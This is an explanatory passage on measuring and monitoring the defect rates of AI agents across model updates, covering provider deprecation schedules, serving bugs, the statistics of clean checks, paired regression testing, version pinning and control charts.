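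A manager can test an agent's $1,000 payment limit without waiting for a rare loss. In a copy of the payment system, they can try to send $1,001 from the agent's account and check that the system refuses.

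## Observation over time: model updates and process history

The manager can repeat the $1,001 test at any time, and the result holds until somebody changes the payment system. A defect rate takes much longer to measure. By the time the manager has checked enough tasks to trust the rate, the agent may be running on a different model.

### What can change

The model is only one part of an agent that can change. The provider may also update the software that runs the model, and the company may alter the agent's instructions, tools or memory of earlier work. Somebody may reorganise a client database without telling anyone. Any of these changes, or a change in the task mix, can affect the defect rate.

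Providers announce the largest changes in advance. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to the *Model deprecations* schedule on its developer site. It gave notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and retired it on 30 November. Opus 4.5 is due to follow on 22 January 2027. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only about two weeks. In June 2026 it announced that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December.

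A provider can also move a company to a new model without the company doing anything. Some model names are aliases, which the provider points at whichever version is newest. Google Cloud has aliases that switch automatically when a new stable version of Gemini comes out. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists five updates to the model behind the name "chat-latest" between 5 May and 24 November 2026, though OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

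### Changes behind an unchanged name

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving systems that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, while the model names stayed the same. The first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next token.

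A fault in a small share of requests can affect many agent tasks, because an agent may make dozens of requests per task. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, a task with 40 requests has a 27% chance of including at least one. In practice, Anthropic's routing tended to keep sending a user to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted.

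Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

A customer's control chart could easily have missed it too. Suppose the fault raised the defect rate from 2.9% to 20% on the tasks it affected. With 0.8% of tasks affected, the overall rate would be 3.0%, too small a rise to notice. Only if the worst hour's share of 16% had lasted all week would the rate have reached 5.6%, above the chart's upper limit of 4.5%.

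A similar episode in 2026 involved neither the model nor its serving software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. It told users about this in a message inside the product.
- On 26 March, it released a bug that affected any session left idle for over an hour. From then on, the software discarded Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices.
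- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep most final replies to 100 words, which, together with other changes to the instructions, made Claude's code worse.

Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Weeks of testing had also found nothing wrong with the length instruction, until one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is hard to detect. A tester needs about 2,900 separate tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in success from 80% to 77%.

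Improvements can make old results misleading as well. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations. A company that tested the agent on scanned invoices during those three days might have rejected it because of the bug.

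### How many clean checks a low defect rate takes

Suppose the manager wants to show that fewer than one task in 1,000 has a major defect, such as a missing termination clause. If the true rate is *p* and the checks are independent, *n* checks in a row find nothing with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

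A bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean checks, or 15 weeks at 200 checks a week. If the model changes every seven weeks and each change makes the earlier checks worthless, the manager never gets beyond 1,400 clean checks on one version, so the bound never falls below about 0.21%.

The seven-week interval is an assumption, but a plausible one for a company that always moves to the newest model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol exactly seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Sol, but released GPT-6.1 Sol one week after GPT-6 Sol. The table shows the bound for other periods, assuming 200 checks a week and no defects found.

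| Time on one version | Clean checks | Upper bound on the defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 200 | 1.5% |
| 7 weeks (assumed interval) | 1,400 | 0.21% |
| 60 days (Anthropic's minimum notice) | about 1,700 | 0.18% |
| 15 weeks | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 6 months (OpenAI's usual minimum notice) | 5,200 | 0.06% |
| 1 year | 10,400 | 0.03% |

If the manager starts testing a replacement on the day notice arrives, 60 days is too short to show a rate below 0.1% at this pace, while six months is long enough.

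The agent's true rate of major defects also has to be well below 0.1% for it to have a good chance of passing. At exactly 0.1%, it would get through 3,000 checks without a major defect only 5% of the time. For an even chance, the rate would have to be about 0.023%. If the manager finds one major defect, the number of checks needed rises to about 4,700, which takes nearly 24 weeks.

Checking faster would help, and it would not cost more, since 3,000 checks at $5 each cost $15,000 at any pace. The manager could review all 1,000 tasks a week for the first three weeks after an update and then return to a small sample. However, if the checks come in clusters of five with a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster, the bound from 1,400 clean checks weakens, rising to roughly 0.39%.

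### The same tasks on two versions

The calculation counted all earlier checks as worthless after an update, which is probably too pessimistic. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tests how much survives an update in one repetitive job, judging how relevant a document is to a search query. It counts a correct judgement as lost when the old version's label matched a human judge's and the new version's label does not. Moving from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3.0 lost 22.6% of the correct judgements. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 lost 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another, so the loss depended on the prompt as well as the model.

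Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right, while Llama 3 got wrong 21.8% of those that Llama 3.1 got right. Together these figures imply that upgrading to Llama 3.1 produced about 19% more correct judgements. The measure is strict, since a label one grade away from the human's counts as a regression just as a complete reversal does.

A manager can make the same comparison by running 200 old tasks on the new version. Suppose 20 newly pass and 12 newly fail.

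| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passed** | 148 | 12 |
| **Old version failed** | 20 | 20 |

The success rate rises from 80% to 84%. Only the 32 tasks whose results changed help determine which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of those tasks would be as likely to change in one direction as the other, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 20 to 12 would happen about 22% of the time. The improvement is therefore not statistically significant. With the same proportions, a test would need about 385 tasks to reach significance at the usual 5% level.

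Twelve of the tasks that used to pass (7.5%) now fail. If one of them is the monthly payroll, the company may be worse off despite the higher average.

Some of these failures may be random. The erratic agent from the repeated-run experiments, which succeeds 80% of the time on every task, would produce about 32 new passes and 32 new failures if it ran the same 200 tasks again without an update. The manager should run the 12 tasks another five times on each version and ignore the first results, because the tasks were chosen based on them. A task that the old version passes every time and the new one fails every time has almost certainly regressed. At the costs in the flight-delay experiment, the 120 runs would total about $10 to $223.

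Retesting only the tasks most likely to regress would be cheaper. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals, available when the models answer, that could predict which tasks those are, and found none that works universally. Without one, the manager is better off rerunning a random sample, plus every task whose failure would be expensive.

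### When old results still count

People who certify safety-critical software face a similar question when a supplier improves a program that has a long record of safe use. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old program's failure rate is below 0.1%, and 90% sure that the new program is no worse. The probability that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 5% + 10%, so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new program's failure rate is also below 0.1%. Even a perfect record for the old program would not raise this figure above 90%. The assessor's main task is therefore to justify the belief that the change did no harm.

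Retesting is one way to justify it, but it does surprisingly little for the old results. A task can fail on the new version only if it already failed on the old one or has newly regressed, so

P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(old passes and new fails).

Suppose 15 weeks of clean checks have put the old version's error rate below 0.1%, and the manager reruns 200 of those tasks on the new version without finding a regression. The regression rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so the bound on the new version's error rate is 1.6%. The 200 clean results on the new version would have given a bound of 1.5% without any history.

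History is more useful when the manager can show that a change affects only some of the tasks. For example, suppose the company replaces a payment tool that 10% of tasks use, and the agent's logs show which tasks those are. Of the 3,000 clean checks, 2,700 involved tasks that never touch the tool, so the bound for those tasks is 0.11%. If the manager runs 300 clean tests of the new tool, the bound for payment tasks is 1%. The overall bound is

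0.9 × 0.11% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.2%,

with at least 90% confidence that both parts hold. Ignoring the history and testing 300 tasks of all kinds would give a bound of 1%. This method doesn't work for a new model, because every task goes through the model.

Drawing on the theory of change detection, Xie similarly argues that old guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt when monitoring shows a break in behaviour. Some of what the manager learned remains useful. The list of past failures provides test cases for the new version, and the consequences of missing a court deadline are the same whichever model is in use.

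Some fixes also last longer than others. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of coding agents, replays five past failures with and without their fixes. One fix is a program that intervenes before the agent can run a command that had wiped uncommitted notes. Another is an instruction to check the newest log entry before quoting a decision. The program should work with any model whose commands pass through it, while the instruction works only if the model follows it. The study tested two of its scenarios on older models, with three runs of each combination. Three runs are too few to establish reliability, since even three clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

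### How factories requalify a changed process

Manufacturers don't rely on old results after a major change either. In the car industry's production part approval process, a supplier must notify the customer before changing a material, installing new tooling or moving production to another plant. The supplier then makes a trial batch under normal production conditions, traditionally at least 300 consecutive parts. It submits measurements from the batch, an updated failure analysis and an updated inspection plan, and waits for approval before shipping.

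A batch of 300 is enough partly because the supplier measures the parts. On the shaft line, the tolerance extends four standard deviations either side of the target. If the diameters follow a bell curve centred on that target, about one shaft in 16,000 is out of tolerance. Measuring 300 shafts determines the standard deviation to within about 8%. Even if it were 8% higher than estimated, only about one shaft in 4,700 would fail. If 300 agent tasks all pass, we can conclude only that the defect rate is probably below 1%. The factory's estimate depends on the diameters following the bell curve far from the average, but pass or fail results cannot support this kind of estimate.

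A manager can still copy the procedure. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the old and new models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. The new version can run on a copy of each day's work while the old one serves clients, as long as the new version cannot send emails or make payments.

The manager does not have the car maker's power to refuse a change. A car maker can reject a part made by a changed process, and the supplier may have to keep making the old version. A model provider decides when to retire a model, and most customers have to switch to another model by that date.

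### What pinning a version fixes

Pinning means requesting a specific version of a model instead of an alias. It gives the manager time to build up evidence. Sonnet 4.5, which carried a version date of 29 September 2025, stayed available for 14 months. At 200 clean checks a week, that is long enough to put an upper bound of about 0.025% on the defect rate. But pinning keeps only the model constant, and other parts of the agent can still change.

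| What changes | Who controls it | Usual notice | Does pinning the model prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind an alias | Provider | Sometimes none before the switch | Yes |
| Retirement of a pinned model | Provider | Usually weeks or months | No |
| Serving software | Provider | Often none, or a later report | No |
| Agent software and its built-in instructions | Software vendor | Release notes, at best | No, but the company may be able to pin the software too |
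| The company's own instructions, tools and data | Company | As good as its own records | No |
| Websites and other outside sources | Their owners | Usually none | No |

Pinning would not have prevented either Anthropic episode, because the model names stayed the same. Keeping a test identical can also be hard. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the temperature setting, so a manager who adopts it cannot repeat old tests at temperature zero. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation platform. The manager should therefore keep the test tasks and their results somewhere the provider does not control.

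Some companies can keep a model for longer. OpenAI offers some customers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and Anthropic notes that Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service for Claude set their own retirement schedules. A company that runs a model with published weights on its own machines can keep the model and its serving software indefinitely. However, the old model's defects also remain. In the paired test, refusing the update would avoid up to 12 regressions but give up 20 improvements.

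To detect unannounced changes, the manager can run a fixed set of reference tasks every day, much as a factory checks its gauges against a steel block. Fifty tasks would cost between $4 and $93 a day at the prices in the flight-delay experiment. These daily runs would reveal a large drop in performance within days, but not a fault that affects one task in a hundred.

### Control charts for groups of agents

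Some agents change as they learn from their work, which makes it hard to choose which past results a control chart should use as its baseline. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested two choices of baseline on a simulated group of five agents. The agents had to answer 50 questions, 40 with fixed answers and 10 with answers that changed from time to time. Each agent began with a different fifth of the answers and learned the rest by asking the others.

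The researchers reduced the differences between the group's answers at different times to one number per round and plotted it on a chart. When they fixed the chart's limits using rounds 100 to 300, it repeatedly gave false alarms as the agents kept learning. When they recalculated the limits from the latest 200 rounds, most points stayed within them.

With moving limits, the chart may raise no alarm if performance deteriorates slowly enough, because the baseline shifts with it. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitoring method faces a trade-off between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow harm.

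Another of their results shows why stability is a poor measure of quality. Agents that never replaced an existing answer soon settled into an unchanging pattern, which would look ideal on a control chart, but their accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than chance.

The main simulations are small and use an older model, GPT-4o mini. To save money, the researchers replaced the model with a simple stand-in when they needed hundreds of runs. They also calculated each point on the chart using data from later rounds, which a manager watching a live system would not have. The experiments therefore illustrate the trade-off but do not show how well such a chart would work in a company.

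Machinists have a partial solution to slow change. A cutting tool wears a little with every shaft, so some factories use charts whose centre line slopes to follow the expected wear. The tolerance on the drawing stays fixed, and the operator changes the tool before the shafts go out of tolerance. Similarly, the manager can let a chart follow the agent's recent defect rate but also set a fixed maximum, such as 5%, above which the agent stops work, however gradually the rate rose.
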